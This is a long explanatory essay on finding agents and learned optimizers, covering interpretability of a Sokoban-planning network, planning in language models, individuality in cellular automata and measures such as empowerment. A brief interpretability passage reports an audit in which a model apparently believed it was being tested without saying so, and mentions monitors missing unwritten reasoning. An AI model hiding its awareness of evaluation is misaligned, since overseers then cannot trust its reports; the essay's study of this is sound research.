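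The network then extends the route using kernels, small sets of weights that it applies in the same way at every square. One kernel copies a high number one square to the right, from square 1 to square 2. Another copies a high number one square to the left, from square 4 to square 3. The two ends meet and the route is complete. These weights reflect the game's rule that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. Nobody gave the network a world model, but Taufeeque and colleagues regard these weights as part of one.

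Other kernels let a route turn a corner by copying a high number from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. These kernels have smaller weights, so routes usually run straight until something blocks them. Walls produce negative numbers, which stop routes from growing through the walls.

Negative values also let the network abandon a dead end. When a route hits a wall, the kernels that extended the route carry negative values back along it, weakening it so that another can grow. In one large level, a route grew from the target, hit a wall, retreated to an earlier junction and took the other branch. When the researchers reran the level but made the negative values near the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall instead of backtracking.

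They repeated this test on 512 levels, at squares where part of a plan had lost more than half its strength just after the value at a neighbouring square turned negative. Making that value positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels, which hold moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. The figure was 48.9 per cent in short-term channels, which hold the next ten or so moves. Negative values in short-term channels have other uses, which probably explains some of the difference.

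One of these uses is choosing between routes. If two routes lead from the same box, the short-term channels for their first moves suppress each other on the box's square, so a slight lead in one grows until only that direction remains. In a level where "down, then right" and "right, then down" were equally good, both routes appeared at first, then only one remained. After the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active.

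Long-term channels don't take part in this competition. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel can store the second push until the player has made the first. The player's channels copy the route planned for the box and add a path for walking to the box. A few other channels pick out the direction marked on the player's current square, which becomes the next move.

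### Testing the explanation

If the path channels store the plan, erasing them between moves should reduce the network's performance more than erasing other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues set the stored values of a group of channels to zero at each step and let the network recalculate them from the current picture. The channels could still respond to the board but could no longer carry information forward. On levels of medium difficulty, this cut the solve rate by 57.6 per cent for the 59 path channels and by 10.5 per cent for the other 37. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random cut it by 41.3 per cent, so group size alone doesn't explain the difference.

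The researchers also edited channels to change the network's next move, and tested this on 10,000 moves. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3 per cent of cases, and editing the player's channels worked in 53.2 per cent. The rates with the earlier probes were 82.5 and 20.7 per cent, so most of the improvement was in controlling the player. The test included moves where the player was pushing a box, when the player's channels don't matter. Editing the channels for the next move worked about 99 per cent of the time, but those channels are so close to the output that this result is weak evidence of planning.

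Taufeeque and colleagues also used their explanation to repair a failure. The network had trained on 10 by 10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before they were complete. When they strengthened the weights that update and maintain the stored values, the network solved a 40 by 40 level it had previously failed. The main text gives the factor as 1.4, but the appendix reports that a factor of 1.2 solved the level and that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. To run the network on large boards, they also had to replace its final stage with a probe that agreed with the original about 78 per cent of the time. Even so, anyone who thought the network had memorized responses to small boards would not have expected the repair to work.

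Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed similar path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same competition between directions. All of them had the same design and played the same game. The researchers describe the original network as only partially reverse-engineered. They can't explain when it switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the whole plan.

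### Is it a learned optimizer?

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives the standard definition of a learned optimizer. A system is an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. An optimizer produced by training is a learned optimizer, or mesa-optimizer. Researchers want to find such systems because their objectives may differ from the ones they were trained on.

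Taufeeque and colleagues changed their view of the Sokoban network between 2024 and 2025. In 2024 they defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense, because they had found no sign of several plans existing at once and a probe for the value of a plan had failed. *Pacing Outside the Box*, also from 2024, nevertheless called the network a mesa-optimizer. By 2025 they had found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them, and they wrote that their work settles whether agentic learned optimizers exist.

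The case depends on a route's strength acting as a value function, a measure of how good a choice is. Targets strengthen the routes that lead to them, obstacles weaken the routes that hit them, and the strongest route usually wins. But the network's values don't match its training reward, which was +1 for placing a box on a target, +10 for finishing the level and −0.1 for every step. A route that needs six extra pushes therefore earns 0.6 less reward. An accurate value function would give the longer route a lower value, but in this network a route's strength doesn't reflect its length.

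The network usually takes the shorter route anyway, because both routes grow at the same speed and the shorter one is finished first. To test whether length itself mattered, the researchers placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter route was two squares short, it chose the shorter.

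The researchers interpret this as showing that the network truly prefers the plan closest to completion. One could equally say that the network prefers short routes and uses a race to estimate their length, and that the experiment rigged the race. Armstrong and Mindermann described this problem, in which one policy can be split into goals and methods in several ways. Examining the weights shows exactly how the network chooses and lets researchers correctly predict what it will do in rigged cases, but it doesn't determine which part of the mechanism to call the goal.

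Whether the network meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition depends mostly on how strictly one reads "explicitly". The network compares alternatives, but no part of it calculates how much reward each would bring. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues say in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, that they can identify "sort of a value function". A loose reading would include very simple systems, such as the network in *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, which solves mazes by blocking off dead ends until only the path between two points remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. The Sokoban network does considerably more than this, and there is strong evidence that it plans, but weaker evidence that it has an explicit objective.

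Whether the network is also an agent depends on the definition, because its policy is frozen. If an experimenter moved a wall or a target, the network would immediately draw a new route. But if the experimenter changed the rules so that each push moved a box two squares, the kernels would still extend routes one square at a time, and the plans would presumably fail. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the agent is therefore the network together with its training process. Their test would treat the frozen network the same way as a lookup table, although, unlike a lookup table, the network works out routes for levels it has never seen. Under the broader definition of an agent as a system that steers outcomes toward a goal, the network qualifies as long as the rules stay the same.

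### Detection or confirmation?

Before they examined the network's internals, the researchers knew the rules of the game, the reward, and that the network played better with extra time. They also knew that a plan in Sokoban would consist of movements between squares, and the network's channels had the same layout as the board. Bush and colleagues chose in advance which two pieces of information to look for, and labelled each square by observing what the network went on to do. When Taufeeque and colleagues began examining the weights in detail, Bush and colleagues had already suggested that the network searched from both ends.

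The work therefore confirms that a particular network plans, rather than detecting an unknown planner. The test was demanding because the explanation could have failed at several points. For example, removing the connections between directions might have had no effect. The researchers also discovered things they hadn't assumed, including the separate long-term channels and the fact that routes lose no value as they get longer.

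Their slides describe a more ambitious aim, which is to tell reliably whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is. Someone could test that ability by giving investigators several networks, including some that don't plan, without revealing what they do. An investigator given the Sokoban weights and a stream of unlabelled inputs could still find activations that predict outputs many steps later, but recognizing them as pushes of a box would be much harder. The goal might be easier to infer, because routes grow from particular squares in the input and end there.

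The researchers came somewhat closer to such a test with the additional networks, because they labelled the channels with a program instead of by hand. But the program searched for channels that predicted future movements of the player or a box, so it already had the right list of movements to look for. Measured against the hand-assigned labels on the original network, it identified the movement channels with an F1 score of 73.7.

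### Chess, a maze and number sequences

Several earlier studies had found parts of what the Sokoban work put together. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) tested the chess program Leela's network, without its usual search program, on puzzles that require looking ahead. The network's current choice depended unusually strongly on activations at the square where the best move two turns later would land. A simple probe predicted that later move with 92 per cent accuracy.

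The chess result shows that a network playing without tree search can look at least a few moves ahead. AlphaGo's play had not established whether a network could do this. The result doesn't show a general procedure for generating and comparing plans, and *Pacing Outside the Box* notes that it isn't clear whether Leela plans step by step.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini et al., 2023) studied a network that guided a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was placed elsewhere after training, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found eleven channels that represented the goal by tracking the position of the cheese, and they could partly redirect the mouse by editing these channels. Someone who found only these channels would have concluded that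 the mouse wants cheese and missed its tendency to head for the corner. The channels also don't show whether the network plans a route or only reacts to where the cheese is.

Another study found optimization without an agent. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, trained networks to predict the next item in sequences generated by a hidden linear rule. Each item s was a list of numbers, and the network saw a different rule in each sequence. The researchers found that successive layers behaved like steps of an algorithm that looks for the matrix W with the smallest total error so far:

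L(W) = ½ Σ ‖s_(i+1) − W s_i‖².

The network thus searches, with its weights frozen, for a W that is good by an internal standard. But W only predicts the next item, and nothing the network does affects that item. Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this may be a form of learned optimization but say it isn't agentic behaviour. A learned optimizer need not be an agent, so finding one in a system doesn't settle whether the system contains an agent.

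### Planning in language models

Language models produce text one token at a time, and researchers have used rhyme to test whether they plan any of it in advance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model's next line ended in "starving rabbit". An internal component representing "rabbit" was active before the model began that line. When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

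Hanna and Ameisen use this result to define planning by two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it reaches "accountant".

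Among Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when the next word required it. Researchers found components inside the models that represented words such as "accountant". Removing these components made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely, even in models that usually got it wrong. The components had almost no effect when the correct word was "a", probably because the models choose "a" by default.

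The results for rhyme were weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the components that represented the sound at the end of the first line, the largest models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the words before the new rhyme did not clearly lead up to it any better than the original words had. The models planned forward to some extent but showed little sign of planning backward.

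In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) show that probes can predict a model's coming rhyme from activations that have little effect on it. They examined 14 models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the rhyme from activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a prompt that called for a different rhyme. This produced the new rhyme 67 per cent of the time in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, but no more than 7 per cent of the time in any other model.

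Most of the other models relied on the last word of the first line. When Ma and Rui replaced the activations for "fright" with those for "fear", for instance, one model ended its line with "appear". The rhyme could also be detected at the line break, but these models made little use of it there. In the Gemma model, five attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, accounted for about 90 per cent of the effect at the line break. These figures are rough because they come from only five pairs of prompts.

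A plan that a model writes out isn't reliable evidence of an internal plan either. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reconstructed the moves that language models considered in their written reasoning. The models wrote about long sequences of moves, but a strategy that ignored the later moves best explained their choices. People searched further ahead, and their skill depended on it. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a model trained to play noughts and crosses. In one game, it wrote that the board had two O's and one empty square. The board actually had one O and six empty squares, but the model still made the best possible move, so its choice evidently didn't depend on its description of the board.

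### Looking for less than a complete explanation

The Sokoban network has about 1.3 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. After years of work, researchers still couldn't label 21 of its channels. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of much larger models, recently gave up complete explanation as its main aim. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months.

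This is partly because full explanations have proved difficult, but Lindsey also describes a more urgent need. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only what they write may miss more. Investigators also want to know what led models to misbehave in recent security incidents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Google DeepMind's team, had described a similar move away from full reverse engineering a year earlier.

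Tools that put activations into words, like the one that picked out models' secret words, suit this narrower aim. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Unlike Bush and colleagues, an investigator using such a tool doesn't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for. But when a description mentions a goal, the investigator still has to intervene to find out whether the goal affects what the model does, as with a successful probe.

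In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, finding an agent would become easier, but labelling neurons would not be enough. Jonas and Kording knew what every transistor in their chip did, yet their methods failed to recover its organization. In the Sokoban network, the labelled channels showed which route the network would take, but the researchers had to study the weights between them to learn how it rejected the alternatives.

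## Finding individuals and agents in cellular automata

In the Sokoban study, researchers knew from the start that the network was the candidate agent and the board was its surroundings. A cellular automaton has no such division. It is a grid of cells that all update together, each following a fixed rule that depends only on its own state and its neighbours' states. An observer who has the rule and the starting grid has full access to the system. If the grid contains an agent, the agent consists of the same kind of cells as everything around it.

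The best-known example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970. Each cell is on or off and has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its neighbours are on, and a cell that is off turns on if exactly three are. Every other cell is off at the next step.

A few small patterns hold together under this rule. A block, which is a two-by-two square of live cells, never changes. A blinker, three live cells in a row, switches back and forth between horizontal and vertical. A glider has five live cells and moves. Here is one at two successive steps:

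```
. # .        # . #
. . #        . # #
# # #        . # .
```

After four steps the glider's first shape reappears, one square down and one to the right. Only one of the five squares it occupied is still on, so the glider persists as an arrangement, not as a set of cells. The rule contains no reference to gliders, but they arise from small random collections of live cells, as *Recursive Distinctioning* (2016) notes, whereas a glider gun, which produces an endless stream of gliders, is very unlikely to appear by chance.

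### What a glider can survive

Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has used the glider as a simple model of a living individual since *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called a system autopoietic if it continually produces its own parts and boundary, as a cell does through chemistry. Beer asked whether a glider does the same through the rule of Life.

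Beer treats each update of a cell as a process that turns the cell on, turns it off, keeps it on or keeps it off. The result of each process helps to trigger others at the next step. In a glider, these dependencies form loops, so the processes keep one another going. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) gives the full network for a glider in any surroundings it can survive. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 links, and 32 of the processes involve waste that the glider leaves behind. Using only the links, a program fitted the processes together like jigsaw pieces and recovered sixteen arrangements, which are the glider's two forms in four orientations and two mirror images.

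Few other studies get from a list of local events to a whole individual so completely. But Beer started with a known glider and traced the processes inside it to show how it holds together. He did not use the method to search an unfamiliar grid for new individuals.

To find out what a glider can respond to, Beer disturbed it in every possible way. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) divides the disturbances into those that destroy the glider and those that don't. Two cases are easy to check by hand, both starting from the first shape above. If a live cell is added two squares above the glider's top cell, the extra cell dies at once and the glider carries on unaffected. If the live cell is added immediately to the left of the diagram's top-left corner, one square has four live neighbours instead of three, so a cell the glider needs never turns on. Three steps after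 the addition, the glider has become a beehive, a ring of six cells that never changes.

Beer sorted the surroundings that a glider survives into six classes, according to the change each triggers in the glider. A glider can't distinguish between surroundings in the same class, because its next change is the same in all of them. Maturana and Varela call the full set of such responses a cognitive domain. "Cognitive" is a strong word for a glider's responses, but the definition is exact and doesn't require guessing what the glider represents.

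It also permits a complete count. Beer and colleagues considered a glider, the cells next to it and the cells next to those, which makes 78 cells and 2^78 possible arrangements. About 183 trillion arrangements have a glider at the centre that will still be a glider after the next step, and another 144 quadrillion have one that will be destroyed. A glider therefore survives one step in about one in 786 of the arrangements that contain it. This understates its chances in practice, because the count gives every arrangement equal weight, and most arrangements have far more live cells than a settled Life grid, which is mostly empty.

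### An individual, but hardly an agent

Beer treats the glider as an individual because it has a boundary of sorts, it keeps itself going, and there is a clear difference between its survival and its destruction. Describing the grid in terms of gliders is also useful. In *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* (2020), Beer followed the density of gliders over time from random starting grids and used the processes that create, preserve and destroy them to explain how it changed.

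The glider has much less of what an agent needs. If something turns it, it doesn't return to its old course, so it can't be said to steer toward a destination. It also does nothing to avoid danger, which weakens the case that it pursues its own survival. Beer and colleagues point out that a glider is sensitive only to its own cells and the ones next to them, while its survival also depends on cells one layer further out. By the time those cells affect it, it has already moved.

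Kenton and colleagues' test is awkward to apply here, because one rule governs both the glider and the effects of its movements. An experimenter who changes the rule to alter those effects also changes the glider. The experimenter can still rearrange the surroundings, for example by placing blocks that destroy every glider arriving along a certain path. The next glider will still take that path, since it has no way to learn about the blocks.

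Even the boundary between a glider's life and death involves a choice. Beer and colleagues count a glider as dead if anything disrupts its organization for a single step. They note that the boundary would be different if they counted a glider that re-forms immediately afterwards as having survived.

A bigger problem is that other patterns qualify too. According to *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2020), Beer found that blocks and blinkers also meet Maturana and Varela's conditions. The paper's working hypothesis is that every pattern that stays still, oscillates or travels meets them. A block can even repair itself. If an experimenter deletes any one of its four cells, the empty square has exactly three live neighbours and turns on again at the next step. But a live cell placed beside the block can destroy it. In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues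 disturbed many Life patterns in various ways and found that the ability to recover is rare. Yet even a block, which does nothing when left alone, can recover from losing a cell, so self-repair can't be enough to make something an agent.

### Measuring individuality without naming a pattern first

Other researchers have looked for a quantity that would identify individuals from a system's dynamics, so that nobody has to spot them by eye. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, the complexity scientist David Krakauer and colleagues (2020) propose that an individual is a part of the world that carries information from its own past into its future. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, say that accounts of this type are about how a system maintains predictive autonomy.

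Let S_t be the state of the candidate part at time t, and E_t the state of its surroundings. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits that X reveals about Y, and a vertical bar marks what the observer already knows. What the present reveals about the part's next state then divides into two terms:

I(S_t, E_t; S_(t+1)) = I(S_t; S_(t+1)) + I(E_t; S_(t+1) | S_t).

The first term measures how well the part's current state predicts its next state, and the second measures how much the surroundings add to that prediction. A third quantity, I(S_t; S_(t+1) | E_t), measures how much the part's current state adds to a prediction made from the surroundings. Krakauer and colleagues associate these quantities with different kinds of individual. A high value of the first is typical of an organism. A high value of the third suggests a colony, whose future depends jointly on its parts and surroundings,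 and a high value of the second suggests something driven by its environment.

A single cell with one neighbour is enough to show how they behave. In each row below, the cell is on half the time, and the neighbour is its whole environment.

| How the cell sets its next state | Own state alone | Own state, given the neighbour | Neighbour, given own state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its present state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
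| Copies a neighbour that changes at random | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Turns on if exactly one of the two is on | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Copies a neighbour that alternates between on and off | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The cell in the first row gets the best possible score as an organism, even though it only stays in the same state. The cell in the last row gets the same score in the first column, although it just copies its neighbour. Its state predicts its next one because both follow the neighbour's regular rhythm. An observer with full access could discover this by flipping the cell's state, which would not change its next state. The middle column also gives the right answer, as long as the observer counts the neighbour as part of the environment.

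The measure can also score a system too low. If a system regulates itself so well that its state never varies, its past and future share no information, because its future was never uncertain. A room that a thermostat held at exactly 20°C would score zero. To score it fairly, the observer would have to start the room at various temperatures, and the score would depend on which ones.

A glider raises a different difficulty. These quantities apply most simply to a fixed group of cells, and a glider passes through any fixed group within a few steps. Martin Biehl dealt with this in a 2017 doctoral thesis, *Formal Approaches to a Definition of Agents*, by taking spatiotemporal patterns as the candidates. Such a pattern specifies the states of particular cells at particular times, so it can move and change shape. Biehl counts a pattern x as an entity if every way of cutting it up leaves parts that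 make one another more probable. The measure is

ι(x) = min over π of log₂ [ p(x) / ∏ p(x_b) ],

where π is a way of dividing x into two or more parts x_b, and p is the probability of a pattern when the starting grid is random. The pattern is an entity if ι is above zero.

Suppose a cell is on or off with equal probability and then keeps its state. The pattern "on, on, on" over three steps has a probability of ½. If we cut it into one step and the other two, each part has a probability of ½, so their product is ¼. The whole pattern is twice as probable as that, which gives a score of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Cutting it into three gives 2 bits, so the minimum is 1 bit and the pattern is an entity. If we add an unrelated cell that happens to be on, the larger pattern has a probability of ¼. Separating the new cell gives a product of ½ × ½, which is also ¼, so the score is 0 and the measure correctly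 excludes the extra cell.

But the entity in this example is again a cell that merely stays on. The measure would also join two distant cells that had both copied a third, though neither affects the other. It also takes a lot of computation. A glider's live cells over five steps make a pattern of 25 cell states, and testing that one candidate means considering about 4.6 × 10^18 ways to divide it.

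Biehl counted an entity as an agent only if it acts, perceives and pursues goals. Action is puzzling in a cellular automaton because the rule determines everything that happens, so he defined it by comparing entities. Roughly, an entity acts if a different entity in the same surroundings would have done something else next, which means the surroundings alone did not determine what happened. An entity perceives those differences in its surroundings that affect what it goes on to do, as in Beer's classes of disturbance. Even blinkers would probably count as acting, since a horizontal one and a vertical one in identical empty surroundings do different things next. The thesis formally defines action and perception but not goals, which would be needed to separate a blinker from an agent.

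### Breeding patterns that survive obstacles

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, note that measures of individuality remain difficult to put into practice. They instead searched for rules under which something like an agent would form in Lenia, a continuous relative of Life. In Lenia, a growth function turns a weighted sum over a cell's neighbourhood into an increase or decrease in the cell's value. People had already found gliders in Lenia by hand, which move smoothly through empty space but often die when they hit something.

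Hamon and colleagues used two channels, which are grids that lie on top of each other and interact. One held obstacles, with a fixed rule that kept living matter out of them. The other held whatever might develop. The search adjusted both the rule of the second channel and its starting pattern, in a repeated cycle:

1. Choose a target position on the grid.
2. Place obstacles at random and run the simulation.
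3. Measure how far the pattern's centre of mass ended up from the target.
4. Use gradient descent, which works backwards through the simulation, to change the rule and the starting pattern so that the pattern ends up closer.

The targets became harder as the search progressed. Random search would have worked poorly, because random rules seldom produce a compact pattern and even more rarely produce one that moves.

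The search produced compact patterns that travelled among obstacles without falling apart. A pattern can detect an obstacle only when the obstacle deforms it, which Hamon and colleagues compare to touch. The deformation then has to spread through the pattern in a way that changes the pattern's direction and restores its shape.

The most convincing results come from conditions that the search had not included. The patterns tolerated changes of scale, cells that updated at random times, and new kinds of damage, including collisions with other patterns. When several shared a grid, they stayed separate, although each had developed alone. Some attracted one another, and some reproduced. There would be no particular reason to expect any of this from a pattern fitted only to the obstacles in its training runs.

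The experimenters, however, chose what counted as success. They rewarded a compact pattern for being near a certain point at the end of a run, which it could achieve by steering around obstacles or by being tough enough to bounce off them and keep going. The target was also part of the search rather than the pattern, so if someone chose a new target after the search had finished, the pattern would behave as before, and only a new search would produce a pattern that went there. Kenton and colleagues would presumably treat this case like the thermostat and count the pattern and the search together as the agent.

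Lenia does offer a way around the problem their test had in Life. Because the obstacles have their own rule, an experimenter could change what happens on contact without changing the rule that governs the pattern, for example by making obstacles pull matter in. If the pattern began to keep its distance after a few contacts, it would be adapting within its own lifetime, which surviving an obstacle does not require.

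### Does persistence require a model?

Giulio Ruffini holds that lasting through disturbance is itself evidence of something like knowledge. In *Pattern, Persist* (2026), Ruffini and Castaldo argue that a pattern can last in a changing world only if something regulates it, and that a good regulator has to contain a model of what it regulates. They accept that even a hurricane or a thermostat has such a model. A cell differs from these in how much its model covers and how long it retains what it learns. Ruffini has since applied these ideas to Life in *When Patterns Persist*, a 2026 working paper co-written with an AI agent called Klaus. LuValle and colleagues describe the paper as a study of how organized patterns persist, regulate themselves and disappear.

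If even a hurricane has a model, having a model can't be what makes something an agent. A related preprint, *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026), adds the condition that a pattern is an agent only if the regulator lies inside it. That would exclude a ball resting in a bowl, because the bowl returns the ball to the bottom.

The condition is hard to apply in Life. A block that loses one cell regains it because of the rule that a dead cell with three live neighbours turns on. This rule operates everywhere on the grid, including inside the block, so whether the block contains a regulator depends on whether the observer counts the rule as part of the block or part of its world. Abel and colleagues' point that agency depends on the observer's frame therefore applies even to a pattern of four cells.

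### Could a pattern take over the grid?

No known glider or block comes close to a full agent, but Life could in principle contain one, since logic gates and a working computer can be built in it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) uses Life as an example of a world in which an agent could be an automaton simulated by the grid. It proves that if the automaton's boundary cells are also its inputs and outputs, the automaton is equivalent to a policy with memory acting in a partly visible environment. The textbook division between agent and world then holds exactly. The proof shows what a clean boundary would be, but it assumes the automaton's location is known, so it doesn't show how to find such a boundary.

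Alex Flint, who proposed the definition of an optimising system, asked in 2021 how much a pattern in Life could control. He imagined a grid of 10^30 by 10^30 cells. A designer sets the cells in a 10^20 by 10^20 square in one corner without seeing the rest, which start at random. Flint asked whether the corner pattern could make the whole grid look like a smiling face after 10^60 steps.

The corner contains only one in 10^20 of the cells, and most structures in Life stop working if a single stray cell hits them. Some versions of the task are impossible. If the opposite corner held the same pattern turned upside down and everything between was empty, the grid would remain symmetrical forever, so it could never form an upright face. There are also far more possible final grids than possible corner patterns, so most final grids are out of reach. Flint therefore asked only for a close match to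 a simple picture in at least 99 per cent of random starts.

Rivals should be very rare in those starts. A particular pattern of n cells appears at a given position with probability 1/2^n, so 10^60 positions should include any given pattern of up to about 199 cells, roughly a 14 by 14 square. A computer in Life is far larger. The corner pattern would mostly meet ash, the scattered blocks, blinkers and other small debris that random grids settle into. By late 2021, designers of Life patterns had made considerable progress on machines for clearing ash, but they had not shown that these would always work.

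Flint hypothesized that any pattern able to do this would have to perceive, think and act in ways that people would recognize as those of an AI. Several people who replied to him raised a strong objection. Because the ash is much the same everywhere and the rule never changes, a clever engineer could work out a clearing method in advance and build a machine that repeats it across the grid and then draws the face. The intelligence would have gone into designing the machine, as it did with the thermostat.

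Whichever side is right, an observer could look for steering on this scale without first deciding what perception or thought would look like in a grid of cells. They would keep the corner the same, rerun the grid with many different random surroundings, and check whether the same picture kept appearing. Then they would replace the corner and check whether the picture stopped appearing. The picture would have to be specific to count as evidence of steering, since even an empty grid reliably becomes empty again after someone adds one live cell.

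The observer could also search the corner for a small region that determines which picture appears. If editing that region produced a frown as reliably as the original produced a smile, the observer could reasonably say that the region stores the pattern's goal. But a machine that draws a stored image would also pass this test. To tell such a machine from a pattern that works out its own methods, the observer could fill the grid with a kind of debris the designer had not planned for and see whether the pattern found another way to clear it. These experiments would need a much smaller grid, with room for only a much simpler machine, because a full run of 10^60 steps is infeasible.

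## Measuring the causal exchange between a candidate agent and its surroundings

Once an observer has drawn a boundary around a candidate agent, by whatever method, full access lets them measure the causal influence that crosses it. They can change something inside and record what happens outside, or the reverse. Several researchers have summarized such experiments in one or a few numbers, which raises the question of whether a high enough value indicates an agent.

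### What a system could do: empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no plans to open a bottle. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to introduce a measure that Klyubin and colleagues proposed in 2005. Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that a system's actions could carry to its own later sensations:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S′).

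A is an action or a sequence of actions, S′ is what the system senses afterwards, and the maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions. A system scores zero if its actions make no difference it can sense, and log₂ N bits if it can reliably bring about any of N distinguishable outcomes.

The mouse on the ice has a 0.75 probability of ending up in the square it chose. Its empowerment over one move is 1 − h(0.75) = 0.19 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Its empowerment would be 1 bit on a dry floor and zero if the mouse slipped half the time.

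This calculation doesn't include the cheese, so a mouse that seeks cheese, one that avoids it and one that moves at random all get the same score. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that the formula has no variable for a goal, and that the maximum is used to score a situation, not to predict what anyone will do. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) also treats empowerment as a property of the link between a body and its environment, whatever controls the body. If an observer counts turning the steering wheel and pressing the pedals as a car's actions, an empty car has as much empowerment as one with a driver.

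The measure's inventors intended it for a different use, so this isn't a flaw. Salge and colleagues present the measure as an all-purpose motive, based on the hypothesis that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were keeping their options open.

### What a system needs to know: semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, measure something closer to purpose. They scramble what a system knows about its surroundings and check whether it still persists. The value of the information is

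ΔV = V(intact) − V(scrambled),

where V is the system's viability, or how well it has kept itself going, after a chosen length of time.

Three thought experiments illustrate this. If someone swaps rocks between fields, the rocks last just as long. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean also continue much as before. But birds that remember where they hid food are more likely to die if someone moves them to another forest, so their memories have a high value.

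Only some of the information a system has matters to its survival. In a small simulation, food lies in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle place knows which one, which is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the middle three places. That takes 1.37 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call this smaller amount semantic information. They also define a version for information that a system gathers as it goes along, as *E. coli* does when it climbs a sugar gradient.

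The value of information can be negative. For example, a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better without the information. But the amount of semantic information is never negative, because it includes every bit that affects survival, whether it helps or harms.

The observer still has to choose what counts as surviving. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy, which is high when a system stays within a small range of states. The obvious alternative, the probability that the system is alive, requires a list of living states, which would be extremely hard to draw up even for *E. coli*. One drawback of negative entropy, which they acknowledge, is that a person who reliably turned into a rhinoceros would count as having persisted, because humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy.

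They defend choosing viability because, unlike most goals, it makes sense for any physical system, and because achieving almost any goal requires continuing to exist. But some agents pursue goals that are unrelated to survival or conflict with it. A chess program keeps running whether or not it has information about where the pieces are, so by this measure that information has no value for it. A honeybee that detects an intruder and stings it often dies as a result, so the information has negative value for the bee, even though the sting may protect the colony.

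### Flipping one cell at a time

LuValle and colleagues measure influence across the boundary without first assuming any goal, even survival. Their main experiments use a ring of 210 cells, each on or off. At every step, each cell updates according to its own state and those of its two neighbours, and there are 256 possible rules for doing so. Ten adjacent cells are the candidate agent and follow one rule. The other 200 are its surroundings and follow another. After 64 steps, the researchers flip a single cell and compare the next 32 steps with a run in which they left it alone. They calculate three scores, each between 0 and 1:

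- **Outward influence, X.** They flip a cell in the candidate and measure what share of the surroundings changes.
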